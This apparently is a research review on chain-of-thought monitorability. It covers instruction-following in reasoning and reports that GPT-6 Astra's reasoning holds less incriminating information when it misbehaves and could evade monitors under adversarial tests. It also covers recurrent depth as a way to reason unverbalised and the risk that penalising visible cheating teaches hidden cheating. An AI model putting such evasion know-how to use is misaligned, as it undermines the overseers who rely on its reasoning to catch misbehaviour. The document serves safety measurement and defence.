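Van Deventer and colleagues found that many failures begin with the first word. Without special instructions, Qwen3-32B gives the token "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of its reasoning, and OLMo-3.1-32B gives it 99.52%. Instructions make acceptable openings more likely, but the combined probability of those openings stays below 0.25% on average. A model told to write only in capitals therefore breaks the rule at once and usually keeps breaking it.

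The researchers banned the two usual opening words and let the model choose another. They also put an example of compliant reasoning in the prompt. The table shows average compliance on eight kinds of instruction, where 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Usual openings banned | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| Usual openings banned, with an example | 0.490 | 0.374 |

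A low score can therefore come from a fixed habit at the start rather than a general lack of control. This makes a low score less reassuring, because a model can open in its usual way and still leave something out later.

Models also responded differently to instructions to leave something out than to other instructions. Supplying a compliant opening helped them follow many instructions to add markers or change style, but did little to help them avoid a particular word. Across 12 models, those better at following omission instructions tended to be slightly worse at following addition and style instructions.

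The link with monitorability is uncertain. On physics questions, models that were better at adding or restyling text tended to have more monitorable reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at omitting a word tended to have less monitorable reasoning, but the correlation of −0.55 falls just short of the roughly ±0.59 needed for significance at the 5% level with 12 models. Reporting omission separately is still sensible, because leaving out a revealing sentence would hinder monitoring more than writing in capitals would.

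### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. It also found that a smaller model that reasoned more could match a larger one that reasoned less, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax".

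GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed the trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was also significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter responses can't fully explain the decrease. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves.

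OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. This conclusion is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

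Controllability rose at the same time, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast. If so, Astra offers much less of the reassurance that came from models failing to follow instructions about their reasoning.

Astra's architecture may also have contributed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. The model can therefore take more successive reasoning steps without putting them into words, which weakens the argument that long calculations have to appear in the think block. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first press report had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the architecture. The published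 results don't separate the effect of recurrent depth from that of training.

### What to keep out of the reward

A developer should keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward, along with any judgment of the think block's tone, honesty, safety or apparent effort. A reward for language consistency is narrower because it can simply count words in the target language, but the developer should compare monitor accuracy with and without it. If a monitor finds cheating, the first step is to repair the task or its tests and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Penalizing the reasoning that revealed the cheating could teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

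To catch accidental grading of the reasoning, the developer should log the exact text that each grader receives and search it for think tags and sentences from the reasoning block. A stronger check is to replace the reasoning in stored responses with unrelated text, leave the answers unchanged, and grade the responses again. If the grades change more than they do when identical text is regraded, the reasoning is reaching the grader.

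Monitorability needs tests in which the developer knows what the model did, such as planted hints or tasks with a known loophole. A useful score is

√(share of bad responses caught × share of good responses cleared)

A monitor that catches 60% of misbehavior and clears 90% of good behavior scores 0.73, while one that never flags anything scores 0, however rare misbehavior is. The developer should run these tests on the starting model and at regular points in training, with the same monitor and questions each time. The developer should also report results for easy and hard tasks separately, because an average can hide a decline on tasks the model no longer needs to reason about in writing.

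Developers can use the same checkpoints to draw a sample for people to read, score the model on instructions to omit something, and measure the share of responses with a missing or repeated closing tag. They should keep at least one monitor out of both the reward and the choice of which checkpoint to release. Otherwise, a rising score on a monitor might just mean that they have selected for reasoning that satisfies it.
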